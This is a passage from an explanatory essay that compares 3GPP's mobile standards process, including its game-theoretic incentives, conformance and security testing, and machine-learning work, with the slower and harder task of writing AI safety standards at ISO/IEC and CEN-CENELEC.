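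These patents burden everyone who builds to the standard. *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015), the published version of the study, warns that they can raise prices, discourage new competitors and make the standard needlessly complicated. Essential patents have led to large lawsuits between companies such as Apple, Samsung, Google, Motorola and Microsoft. They are also expensive to buy. A group that included Apple and Microsoft paid 4.5 billion dollars for patents from the former Canadian firm Nortel, many of them thought to be essential to 4G.

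Patent royalties give companies a reason to send inventors to every 3GPP meeting, but also to fill the limited time there with proposals that mainly serve to get their patented technology into the standard.

### The standards that lost

Even with these incentives, the industry took a long time to agree on one standard. In the late 1990s Ericsson and Qualcomm fought what Baron and colleagues call a highly public "3G standards war". Ericsson wanted to build on GSM, while Qualcomm wanted a single world standard based on CDMA. They settled the dispute around the time 3GPP was founded, but the industry still ended up with two standards. 3GPP chose a wideband form of CDMA for its radio link, while 3GPP2 developed Qualcomm's version. The two shared much of their technology, but a phone built for one could not use the other.

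Three standards competed at the start of the fourth generation: 3GPP's LTE, 3GPP2's successor to its own system, and the IEEE standard behind WiMAX, which Intel promoted. The IEEE approved the mobile version of WiMAX in December 2005, about three years before 3GPP finished the first release of LTE. In the United States, the operator Sprint launched a WiMAX service in 2008.

LTE won anyway. Most of the world's operators already ran GSM networks, and LTE was the natural next step for them. Verizon, a large American operator with a CDMA network, chose LTE in 2007, and Qualcomm stopped developing 3GPP2's candidate the following year. Each choice like this gave manufacturers a bigger market for LTE equipment and made the alternatives less attractive. Sprint announced in 2011 that it would build an LTE network too.

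The industry took about 18 years to converge, counting from the first CDMA standard, published in 1993. The IEEE also works by consensus and finished its standard first, so neither an agreed text nor a head start was enough to prevail. LTE's biggest advantage was the number of operators and manufacturers that expected each other to use it.

### Two games

A simple two-company model shows why mobile companies follow a standard once they have agreed on it, and why AI companies might not.

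In the mobile game, each company builds its products with technology A or technology B. The first company prefers A and the second prefers B, but both do badly if their products can't connect. In the safety game, each company either complies with an AI safety standard or ignores it. Complying takes 4 from a company's payoff and adds 3 to every company's payoff, including its own, because an accident at one developer would damage trust in all of them. The numbers are illustrative. In each pair below, the first company's payoff comes first.

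| Mobile standard | Payoffs | AI safety standard | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build A | 12, 10 | Both comply | 2, 2 |
| First builds A, second builds B | 2, 2 | Only the first complies | −1, 3 |
| First builds B, second builds A | 2, 2 | Only the second complies | 3, −1 |
| Both build B | 10, 12 | Neither complies | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mobile companies agree on B. The first company would have preferred A, but it earns 10 by keeping to the agreement and only 2 by breaking it. The agreement is self-enforcing, so nobody has to check whether the companies comply or punish them if they don't.

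Reaching the agreement is harder. If the companies choose without consulting each other, each has to guess what the other will do. Let q be the probability that the second company builds A. The first company can expect 12q + 2(1 − q) from building A and 2q + 10(1 − q) from building B. These are equal when q is 4/9, so the second company builds B, its favourite, with probability 5/9. The same calculation gives the first company a probability of 5/9 of building A.

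In this equilibrium, their products fail to match with probability (5/9)² + (4/9)², or about 51%, and each company earns 6.4 on average. If a standards body gets them to agree, even the company that loses the argument earns 10. That is 2 less than it would earn if its rival accepted its technology, but 8 more than it would earn from a mismatch.

Leiponen, drawing on earlier research, also describes much of standard-setting as a coordination game like this one. She adds that companies often cannot tell early on which solution would suit them best, so they care more about having a solution than about whose it is. This is a good reason to start work on a standard before any company has a product to defend.

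The safety game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the second company complies, the first gets 2 by complying and 3 by ignoring the standard. If the second does not comply, the first loses 1 by complying and gets 0 by ignoring the standard. In both cases, the first company does better by 1 if it ignores the standard. The same is true of the second company, so neither complies and both get 0, although each would get 2 if both complied.

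Agreeing on the text of a standard would not change these payoffs. The two companies might even agree quickly if neither intends to comply. The hard part of a mobile standard is mostly choosing one, and 3GPP's procedures help with that. A safety standard also needs something to make companies follow it.

A penalty can do this. If a company that ignores the standard expects to lose p, it gets 3 − p when its rival complies and −p when its rival does not. Complying gives it 2 and −1 in the same two cases, so complying is better in both if p is greater than 1. Because p is the expected loss, the fine must be much larger if the chance of being caught is small. With a 10% chance, it would have to be more than 10.

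A reward for complying works just as well if it is worth more than 1. A long relationship can also work. Suppose the two companies play the game every year, and each complies until the other breaks the standard, then never complies again. Breaking the standard earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, while complying earns 2 every year. Complying is then the better choice if the companies value next year's earnings at more than a third of this year's and each can see what the other is doing.

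### Which game AI developers are playing

Customers could supply the reward. A hospital or bank may prefer a model that has passed an agreed test, and if the extra business is worth more than 1, the developer complies without being forced to. Customers are most likely to reward tests for faults that hurt them, such as false answers or leaks of private data. A bank has less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon.

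The damage from accidents also gives developers a reason to agree, but the model's benefit of 3 already includes avoiding that damage. A developer with an unusually valuable reputation might gain 5 from its own compliance instead of 3. It would then comply whatever the others did, and its rivals could share the benefit without complying.

A third motive, closer to the one in the mobile industry, is to avoid the cost of following several sets of rules. Suppose a developer has to follow a separate set of safety rules in each of three markets, and following each set costs 4 units. One standard that all three markets accepted would cut the total from 12 to 4. Developers would then have a strong interest in agreeing on a standard, even if each argued for the version nearest its existing practice. But this holds only if they have to follow the rules. A penalty, which would probably have to come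 from a law, would therefore make companies comply and also give them a reason to coordinate.

The main reason to expect the second game is the race between developers. Suppose a company that complies alone releases its model two months late and loses business worth 3 to its rival. The lone complier now gets −4 and its rival gets 6. Both companies still get 2 if they comply together, because neither falls behind. But a safety standard needs more enforcement when companies compete harder, because the gain from ignoring it rises, in this case from 1 to 4, and the expected penalty has to be greater than that gain.

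Secrecy makes agreement harder too. Companies can publish their proposals at 3GPP because patents protect the inventions in them, but AI developers rely more on keeping their methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's design and training, citing competition as one reason. A developer may therefore resist a standard that requires it to explain how it trained a model. Secrecy also makes it difficult for rivals to see whether a company is complying, and a long relationship can't keep them both compliant unless they can see this.

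Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post "How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety" disagreed about how much this matters. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.) One feared that standards would slow the most responsible developers and let a developer that ignored the standards win the race. He also thought that a developer would have to go beyond any standard to be safe. Another, who works on standards, replied that standards had succeeded in some of the hardest technical coordination problems so far, such as the web. She was less worried about companies breaking the rules, since the leading developers would have large resources and be under public scrutiny.

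The web is a weak example here because it is a case of the first game. A browser that ignored the web's standards could not display most pages. The sceptic objected instead that the web's protocols had led to countless security flaws that people fixed only later. His opponent answered with the example of encryption, where WhatsApp, Skype and others use the same well-tested protocol. This is a better example because it concerns security, but adopting a good existing protocol probably saves a company work, while many AI safety measures would add work.

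A third commenter supported standards but did not expect them to solve the problem of making AI pursue the right goals. In this commenter's view, standards could steer research towards understanding how models work, limit an AI agent's access to the internet and provide a basis for international monitoring. Even an incomplete standard could bring these benefits, but the limits on agents would still depend on who complied.

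In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI laboratories called for coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

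These statements fit the safety game, in which every company would rather have everyone comply than no one, but they also fit a more hopeful version. If a company's payoff for being the only one to ignore the standard were 1 instead of 3, perhaps because it feared causing a disaster itself, it would prefer to comply as long as its rival did. Companies would then need only a way to check on each other, not penalties. A company would call for coordination in either game, so its statements don't show which one it is in.

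The steps a company takes alone are more informative. Anthropic's commitment suggests that it considers outside evaluators worth having even if its rivals refuse them, though evaluators cost much less than a delayed release. For more expensive measures, OpenAI's position suggests that companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Reuters reported in the same month that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, which would bind its competitors too.

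## What 3GPP can specify and test

Companies can hold each other to a standard only if someone can tell who is following it. This is usually possible in mobile networks because 3GPP mostly specifies interfaces, meaning which messages a phone and a network exchange, in what format and in what order. In a conformance test, a tester can connect a phone to a simulated network, send it a message and compare its reply with the specification. 3GPP also works on security and machine learning, which are much harder to test and are a better guide to how it would cope with AI safety.

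### From a requirement to a certified phone

A phone needs to transmit strongly enough to stay connected at the edge of a cell, but not so strongly that it interferes with other phones. 3GPP's specification for handset radios, TS 38.101-1, sets the maximum power of an ordinary 5G phone at 23 dBm, or about 200 milliwatts. On band n1, near 2 gigahertz, the tolerance is 2 decibels either way, so the phone's maximum must be between about 126 and 316 milliwatts.

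One 3GPP working group writes requirements such as a phone's maximum transmit power, and another writes the tests for handsets. In the test for maximum power, a simulator acts as the base station and keeps sending the phone commands to raise its power until it can go no higher. The tester measures the power at different frequencies in the band and at extreme temperatures and voltages. The phone passes if every reading falls between 20.3 and 25.7 dBm, a range that includes 0.7 decibels at each end for measurement error.

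The Global Certification Forum, an industry body separate from 3GPP, certifies phones. It chooses which of 3GPP's tests a phone must pass, and a recognised laboratory runs them for the manufacturer. Certification is voluntary, but many operators expect it of the phones they sell.

Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems* states that a new radio feature is not complete until 3GPP has defined requirements and test cases for it. By that standard, many features are incomplete when their release ends, because 3GPP does not delay a freeze for unfinished tests. 3GPP can finish the tests later because it knows what form they will take. Each will check a number or a message, and any competent laboratory should get the same result.

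Message formats are easier still, because agreement is enough to make them correct. If all the companies agree that the first eight bits of a message give its type, they need no outside evidence that this is the right place for it.

### Turning security into tests

3GPP cannot settle security by agreement in this way, because a network is secure only if attackers fail, and attackers look for weaknesses the designers did not think of. Security is also the part of 3GPP's work closest to AI safety, where the worst failures may be ones nobody listed in advance.

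3GPP breaks security into requirements that a laboratory can test, one type of equipment at a time. Its security group publishes these in security assurance specifications. *Security Assurance (SCAS) specifications* (Nair, 2024), by the group's chair, lists 20 for particular kinds of equipment, such as base stations, and a general catalogue that applies to many kinds. To write a specification, the group first describes the product and what in it needs protection. It then works out how an attacker could exploit the product, chooses requirements that would stop the attack, and writes at least one test for each requirement.

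The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, decides whether to adopt these specifications for its own testing scheme. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025) insists that a third party must be able to repeat every test, with "no ambiguity as to whether the test passed or failed". It illustrates the method with a requirement for base stations:

- **Threat:** if a base station sends control messages unencrypted, an attacker can intercept them and read the identities of phones.
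- **Requirement:** the base station "shall support" encryption of the control messages it exchanges with phones.
- **Test:** a real or simulated phone registers with the network. The base station chooses an encryption method and tells the phone to start using it. The tester captures the messages that follow.
- **Pass:** the control messages sent to the phone after that instruction are encrypted.
- **Evidence:** a screenshot of the result, for example.

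The test clearly shows that the base station can encrypt control messages, but it does not show whether an operator will configure it to do so. The specifications also assume an attacker with more than basic ability but below the highest level, so the most capable attackers may still be able to compromise a product that passes.

The same GSMA document warns that threats to a partly proprietary feature could be difficult to analyse if there is no general public description of how it works. This problem is occasional in mobile networks, where most functions follow a published specification, but it would be constant with leading AI models, whose developers often keep the design and training secret.

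### How the GSMA's scheme checks vendors

The GSMA's scheme, NESAS, requires the vendor to complete a process audit before the product evaluation. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2023) describes both parts.

The audit covers the vendor's procedures for designing, building and maintaining secure products. The vendor defines these procedures, assesses them against the scheme's requirements and declares that they conform. It then picks an auditor from a panel appointed by the GSMA. The auditor examines whether the procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them.

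In the evaluation, an accredited laboratory runs the tests from 3GPP's security assurance specifications on a particular product. It also looks for evidence that the vendor built the product using the audited procedures.

An audit can reassure customers without exposing trade secrets, because only the auditor sees the vendor's internal processes. AI developers might accept a similar arrangement for the same reason. A process audit also covers some of what product tests miss, such as whether the vendor fixes flaws found after the sale.

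The scheme gives vendors a good deal of control, however. It is voluntary, and the vendor chooses its auditor and receives the laboratory's report. The trade site Commsrisk objects that this lets the vendor decide whether customers see the results. The objection has less force in this market because a large operator can demand to see the report before buying equipment. Members of the public who use an AI model could not make that demand.

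Governments have also adopted the tests. According to Nair, the EU's cybersecurity agency has included 3GPP's and the GSMA's work in its certification framework, and India bases its national requirements on 3GPP's specifications. The GSMA had hoped the industry would not face different rules in every country.

### Flaws in the specification itself

A conformance test compares a product with its specification, so it cannot find a mistake in the specification itself. A product that copies the mistake will pass. Finding such mistakes takes a different kind of analysis, as with 5G's login procedure.

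Joining a mobile network involves the phone with its SIM card, the home network that issued the card, and the serving network whose base station the phone is using. The two networks belong to different companies when a customer is abroad. The phone and the home network share a secret key. The home network issues a challenge that only a phone with this key can answer, and the serving network passes it to the phone. If the answer is right, the phone and the serving network can encrypt their traffic with a new session key derived from the secret key.

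*A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) examines this procedure as 3GPP specified it in June 2018. It uses Tamarin, a program that searches a description of a protocol for any sequence of messages that would defeat a given security goal. The imagined attacker controls the radio link and can intercept, alter or invent messages, but cannot break the encryption. The program considers any number of phones and sessions at once. If it finishes, it returns either a proof that the goal holds or an attack.

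Before they could test the goals, they had to work out what the goals were, because 3GPP had described them in ordinary language scattered through 722 pages in four documents. 3GPP nowhere required the phone and the serving network to agree on a fresh session key for each session, although the procedure is meant to establish such a key.

The analysis also found that the serving network could attach a session key to the wrong customer. The home network sends the material for the key first and the customer's permanent identity later, in a separate message. If two customers log in at the same time, the specification does not guarantee that the serving network will match each identity with the right key. An attacker might exploit this to make phone calls at someone else's expense.

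The flaw was only a few months old. Until March 2018, the draft had the home network send the identity together with the challenge, which ruled out the mix-up. 3GPP then created the flaw by moving the identity to the end, apparently so that a home network would not reveal it to an untrustworthy serving network before the phone had proved it was there. Basin and colleagues proposed either repeating the phone's encrypted identity in the final message, so that the serving network could match the two, or requiring a connection between the networks that keeps sessions separate. They thought the networks probably needed such a connection anyway for reliability, so the practical risk may have been small.

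Another weakness is that the phone can be sure which network it is talking to only after both sides have successfully used the new key. 3GPP left that step to whatever procedure comes next, so the safety of the login depends on every later procedure, including those not yet written. The proposed fix was to include the serving network's name in the part of the challenge that the phone checks. A check with Tamarin confirmed that this would make the step unnecessary.

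The results on privacy were better. 5G encrypts the permanent identity that earlier generations sent openly, and Basin and colleagues proved that it stays secret even from an attacker with a fake base station. But such an attacker could still recognise a phone by replaying an old challenge, because the phone it was meant for responds with a different error message from other phones. The procedure met 3GPP's goal of protecting privacy against attackers who listen without transmitting, but Basin and colleagues thought that goal was too modest.

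They did not expect an easy repair, because hiding the reason for an error would require significant changes to the procedure. Researchers were still working on the problem seven years later, when *Active Attack Resilience in 5G* (2025) proposed a new login procedure to resist attackers who transmit signals. This suggests that these researchers did not consider 3GPP's solution good enough.

The method could fit a fast release cycle. Preparing the analysis took one person several months, but the computer then produced all the proofs and attacks in about five hours. 3GPP could repeat such a check for each proposed change, and it would catch flaws like the one from March 2018. The method works because the protocol is small enough for Basin and colleagues to describe in about 500 lines of code. Nobody knows how to write a comparable description of what a large AI model will do.

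### Protections that operators leave off

A sound protection has no effect unless it is switched on. *Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with SUCI* (2026), from NIST, the US government's standards institute, explains that encrypting the permanent identity is optional for 5G operators. An operator that wants this protection must enable it in the network and on customers' SIM cards, and must choose a setting other than the "null" scheme, which encrypts nothing. NIST urges operators to consider the risks of leaving encryption off.

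Many customers did not have this protection in the first years of 5G. *European 5G Security in the Wild* (2023) examined two operators that ran 5G radio on their existing 4G networks, and found that phones sent their permanent identities unprotected. The encryption requires a 5G core, which these networks lacked. The slow spread of standalone 5G therefore delayed this protection as well as new services.

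Newer measurements are more encouraging. *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026) tested phones and a modem on commercial networks. Three of the seven devices could connect to the standalone networks of two operators, and all three encrypted the permanent identity. The one important exception was a Galaxy S23 with an old SIM card.

The exception was the temporary identifier that a network gives a phone so that it need not keep using its permanent one. This helps privacy only if an observer cannot guess that two successive identifiers belong to the same phone. Lasierra and colleagues collected 3,742 of them:

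| Operator and network | Median step between successive identifiers, as share of the range used | Successive identifiers close enough to link |
|---|---|---|
| A, standalone 5G | 0.04% | 96% |
| A, 5G with a 4G core | 0.11% | 84% |
| B, standalone 5G | 2.74% | about 50% |
| B, 5G with a 4G core | 0.03% | 90% |
| C, 5G with a 4G core | 29.05% | 7% |

If an operator chose each identifier at random, the median step would be 1 − 1/√2, or about 29% of the range. Operator C's median step is almost exactly that. Operator A was practically counting upwards, so someone who collected its identifiers could follow a customer without learning the permanent identity.

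Standalone networks hide the permanent identity, so Lasierra and colleagues had to group values that were close together to guess which identifiers belonged to the same customer. This method may make successive identifiers look easier to link than they are. The conclusion about operator A still holds because its other network, where the customers' identities were known, shows the same pattern. The figure for operator B's standalone network is less certain.

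3GPP makes the stronger methods of generating these identifiers optional, so an operator can follow the specification and still leave its customers easy to track. Operator C's results show that an operator can make tracking harder. Delegates may have found it easier to agree on an optional protection than a mandatory one, but making it optional means some customers don't get it.

Lasierra and colleagues also tested how the Galaxy S23 responds when a fake base station refuses it service. In most cases the phone fell back to an older and less private network, as 3GPP specifies, so 3GPP would have to change the procedure to prevent this. But one kind of refusal froze the phone's modem until the user restarted the connection, and two others made it retry endlessly. Those are the manufacturer's mistakes, and whatever tests the phone had passed before it went on sale had not caught them.

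### What 3GPP specifies about machine learning

Vendors and operators already used machine learning inside their equipment before 3GPP worked on it for the radio link. They didn't need a standard for this as long as each product worked normally with the others. 3GPP became involved when models in phones began to depend on the base station, or models in base stations on the phone.

One such use is choosing a beam. A 5G base station sends its signal in narrow beams pointing in different directions, and a phone normally measures all of them to find the strongest. A trained model can predict the strongest from measurements of only a few, which saves time and power. 3GPP's other two test cases were estimating a phone's position where buildings block the direct signal, and reporting the state of the radio channel more efficiently.

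Delegates studied these uses in Release 18 and produced a general framework. In Release 19 they wrote specifications for predicting beams, positions and changes in the channel. The most difficult case, which took longer, has a model in the phone compress a description of the channel and another model in the base station reconstruct it, so two companies' models have to be compatible. Delegates continued to study this case in Release 19 and began specifying it in Release 20, which also includes the first studies of AI in 6G.

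According to 3GPP (2025), its work on models concentrates on collecting data, monitoring how well a model performs, switching it on and off, and delivering it to the device. 3GPP does not specify the models themselves. Juan Montojo of Qualcomm, who managed the radio project, told a conference in February 2025 that there were no plans to do so.

Ericsson's *How we're solving the standardization challenges of tomorrow's AI-driven networks* describes the exchange between phone and base station. The base station asks which AI functions the phone supports, and the phone answers. The base station then sends information about local conditions, such as those that affect its beams, and the phone uses this information to report which of its functions are suitable and ready to use.

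Older features did not need the last two steps, because a phone that supported a feature could use it anywhere. A model trained in one cell, however, may predict badly in the next, where the beams have a different shape. The phone may also lack the storage for the right model or the battery to run it. The base station only needs to determine whether the function is available and whether to use it, which does not require information about how the model works.

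There are good reasons for leaving the model out. A phone's model depends on that phone's hardware, so one model would not suit every manufacturer. The data used to train it can reveal how the device is built, which manufacturers prefer to keep private. Manufacturers also want to improve their models without waiting for the next release. Ericsson therefore argued that each vendor should deliver models to its own phones over an ordinary data connection, and that operators should be able to see when this happens. Ericsson makes base stations, so it also had an interest in not storing and managing models for thousands of other companies' devices, but its technical argument seems sound.

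### Why learned components are hard to test

The maximum-power test works because a phone tested under the same conditions should give nearly the same reading every time. Nokia explains that this approach is inadequate for a feature based on machine learning, because the feature may perform well in the laboratory and badly elsewhere.

Testing on a random sample can put an upper limit on a model's failure rate. Suppose a beam predictor makes no serious mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen situations. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of that result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only for the kinds of situation in the sample and the version of the model tested.

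Nokia proposes to deal with unfamiliar situations by varying the radio conditions and antenna settings during the test, and by setting a limit on how much worse a model may perform in conditions unlike those in its training. Choosing that limit requires judgement as well as measurement.

Updates are harder to test because manufacturers will want to replace models as conditions change, when the phones are already certified and in use. Nokia calls thorough testing of every update before release "almost impossible". It suggests that the phone should check each new model itself and activate it only if it passes, but this check would also need testing.

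The test equipment can also cause false results. A traditional beam test needs only a few beams, but testing a model may require as many as 64. When two models work together, the laboratory has to supply one of them. A phone's good compression model could then fail because it does not suit the laboratory's reconstruction model. If the laboratory's model is too simple, the test could be a poor guide to performance in real networks. Nokia has been working on specifying this reference model fully or in part, which would standardise some machine learning, but only for the test.

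The problem is manageable in a radio network for two reasons. A phone can check its model's predictions by occasionally measuring all the beams. And because 5G's AI features are additions to older methods, a phone whose model fails can go back to measuring. 3GPP can therefore specify how quickly a phone or network must detect a failing model and switch to the older method, and a laboratory can measure how long this takes.

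Developers of general-purpose AI often have neither advantage. There may be no quick measurement that detects when a model gives a user dangerous advice about chemistry, and a company that has built its business around an AI agent may have no older system to go back to. Methods for evaluating these models are also much less mature than radio testing.

### Can 6G keep up with AI?

AI changes much faster than mobile generations do. The people planning 6G disagree more about how much the specifications should settle in advance than about whether the difference in speed is a problem.

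Peter Merz, Nokia's head of standardisation, argued in an early 2026 interview, Fierce Network's *How does 6G keep up with AI?*, that 3GPP should specify little. He proposed that it define frameworks and interfaces that let companies change their models without revising the standard. He gave the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to data and software tools, as an example. He thought people sometimes expect 3GPP to specify too much.

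Montojo had gone further in his February 2025 talk. AI is due to be part of Release 21 from the start, and he suggested that 6G specifications could be less "watertight", so that companies could use data to determine some settings that delegates would once have fixed. He also thought 6G might begin to allow models that keep learning while in use. So far 3GPP has assumed that training is finished before a model goes into a network.

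Nokia's own testing specialists point out that this freedom makes conformance testing harder. A test can check less when the specification fixes less, and a model that keeps learning is no longer the one the laboratory tested. They therefore want a consistent testing framework from the start of 6G. Their position is compatible with Merz's, since he also asked for clear rules on testability. But the flexible approach moves work from the specification to the tests, so it may not save much overall.

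Luke Ibbetson of Vodafone, a board member of the operators' alliance NGMN, told Fierce Network that operators welcome useful innovation but do not want to replace hardware just to claim a new generation. Software that can change without new hardware suits operators, who worry about cost. It also suits AI, provided that the interfaces chosen in the next few years can carry the information future models need. If they can't, the companies that build those models will have to wait for a later release.

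### Agreeing how systems connect and how they behave

3GPP has dealt with fast-moving AI mainly by leaving the inside of the models, which changes quickly, out of its standards. It can do this because its task is to make equipment work together. A base station can work with a phone's model whatever is inside it, as long as the phone and the base station use the same messages.

AI safety standards mainly have to address how a model behaves, which 3GPP leaves out. Phone makers can make a message format work by agreeing on it, but AI developers can't make a model safe by agreeing that it is. If they all agreed that a model is safe once it refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, answering the remaining request could still help someone do serious harm. Delegates would have to decide how much risk to accept, which they can negotiate. They would also have to find out what a dangerous model can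 do and devise a test that predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, and negotiation can't settle either of those.

The distinction is one of degree. The limit on a phone's transmission power is a rule about behaviour, but 3GPP can test it easily because a few measurements cover nearly everything the rule is about. The temporary identifiers are harder to test, since a tester needs many samples to see whether they are easy to link, but the tester knows exactly what to look for. Testing whether safeguards prevent a general-purpose model from helping with biological weapons is much harder, because users can phrase a request in endless ways and some will try to get around the safeguards.

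People who see 3GPP as a model for AI safety standards can fairly reply that parts of AI safety do resemble interfaces. Developers, laboratories and regulators have to exchange information, and a shared format would make that information easier to compare and combine.

| Document | What a common format could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Which system was involved, what happened, when, and who was harmed | Whether developers notice incidents, and which ones they must report |
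| Evaluation log | The model version, settings, prompts, answers and scores | Whether the test was a good measure of the danger |
| Model documentation | Which facts a developer has to state, and in what terms | Whether the facts are true, and whether the model is safe enough to release |

Software could check most of the middle column. For example, an evaluation log that left out the model's version would fail the check, and nobody would have to argue about whether the model was safe. A committee could probably write such formats in a single 3GPP-style release, and could add fields in the next one as developers learn what they need.

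These formats would help regulators in different countries notice that the same fault had caused harm in several places. They would also help two laboratories that test the same model and reach different conclusions find out why, which they can't do unless both recorded how they ran the test. The GSMA's requirement that every security test specify the form of its evidence serves a similar purpose.

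But an AI developer can fill in a form correctly and still run a weak test. It also has less reason than a phone maker to adopt a common format, since its model works without one. And whoever writes even a simple incident form has to decide which behaviour counts as an incident.

3GPP's treatment of machine learning suggests another option: specifying the controls around a model. A standard could require the company running an AI agent to be able to stop it within ten seconds and to preserve a record of everything it did until then. A laboratory could test both requirements on any model by timing the shutdown and checking the record. Deciding when to stop the agent is harder. In a radio network that decision is simple, because the phone measures the beams and finds that the model's prediction was wrong.

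## How AI safety standards are made now, and how fast

No single body writes global AI safety standards the way 3GPP writes the specifications for mobile networks. An international committee and a European one write formal standards by consensus. Government agencies, company groups and expert panels write other documents that developers can use much as they use standards. The formal committees have been slow, and the European one is so late that the EU postponed part of its AI law. Some of the other groups have produced a document in less than a year, but these documents are somewhat less authoritative and detailed.

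### The international committee

Most formal international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC. It has 45 countries as full members, each with one vote, and 25 as observers, according to Roberts and Ziosi. As of July 2026, it had published 44 standards and had 48 in development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité.

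The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system: the policies, roles and records an organisation uses to control its AI work. A company can pay an auditor to certify that it has such a system, but the certificate does not mean any particular model has passed a safety test. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and the Indian IT company Infosys among the standard's users. Their interviewees called it an exception because few companies adopt international AI standards.

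SC 42 has also begun work on subjects more relevant to the most advanced models. In November 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation, listed projects on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), the risks of generative AI and reports of AI incidents. The guidance on generative AI was still in development in July 2026, more than three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

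The incident project was unfinished too, but its working title had changed from a "reporting framework" to "data elements" for reporting. This suggests the committee has narrowed the project to a common format for the facts in a report.

### Europe's missed deadlines

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the requirements it covers.

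Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, for this work in June 2021. The Commission sent them its request for standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and the Commission then extended it to August 2025, which they also missed.

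The first deadline gave the committee 23 months, but lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when the request went out, and the EU did not publish the final text until July 2024. That left the committee about nine months to write standards from the final text. By comparison, 3GPP plans to leave 24 months between freezing the requirements for 6G and freezing the code.

JTC 21 also could not adopt the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and had to write its own. The European Commission told the Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had examined ISO/IEC 42001 and found it unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management, because the two differ on what "risk" means and on what the management system is for. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which would include losing a contract, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity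 of harm. 3GPP, by contrast, can keep a good part of 5G when it specifies 6G.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of detail, scope and structure, and with how they fitted together. Nine months later, ETUC reported in its newsletter that working drafts on bias and dataset quality were tentatively expected in December, four months after the second deadline.

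EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to pass. The dates below come from the sources already named and from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

| Date | Step | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards | 0 |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes | 23 |
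| August 2025 | The second deadline passes | 27 |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on a draft of EN 18286 | 29 |
| 22 January 2026 | The public enquiry closes | 32 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect | 41 |

The working group agreed on its draft unanimously, but the standard took another year to have any legal effect, so disagreement among the drafters can't explain the last 12 of the 41 months. It may explain much of the first 29, but outsiders can't tell because the committee's working documents are confidential.

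EN 18286 covers governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The harder subjects, including risk management, cybersecurity, bias and human oversight, were still in draft in October 2026, though some of the drafts had moved forward. The Slovenian editions of the drafts on logging and cybersecurity, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026), are dated 1 July 2026.

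The committee had also split one planned document on logging, transparency and human oversight into three. As with 3GPP's self-contained features, a finished part doesn't have to wait for the others.

### Skipping a vote and moving the law

CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures in the autumn of 2025. On 30 September their technical board stopped registering new AI projects that the Commission had not requested, until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. Two weeks later it went further, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes:

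- A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them for information and final comments.
- If the national bodies voted in favour at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without the usual second vote.

The aim was to have the standards by the end of 2026.

Normally the drafters use the comments from the enquiry to improve the text before the national bodies vote on it again. Under the emergency rule, which skips the second vote, the drafters leave the comments for the next version. The committee could therefore publish a standard containing a mistake that a country had already pointed out.

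3GPP also freezes imperfect specifications, but it can approve corrections every three months. A harmonised standard has legal force from the day it is cited. A company that followed a faulty clause would be presumed compliant until somebody changed the text or had the citation withdrawn. The Commission does review each standard before citing it, which should catch the worst mistakes.

Several committee members objected to the measures, warning of damage to consensus and "serious unintended consequences", according to the law firm CMS. ETUC says the committee's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took these concerns into account. CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as temporary and pointed out that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

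The lawmakers moved their own deadline as well. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have begun. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties for sensitive uses such as employment, education and law enforcement now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI safety components in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year late. The lawmakers delayed the duties partly to allow time for the missing standards.

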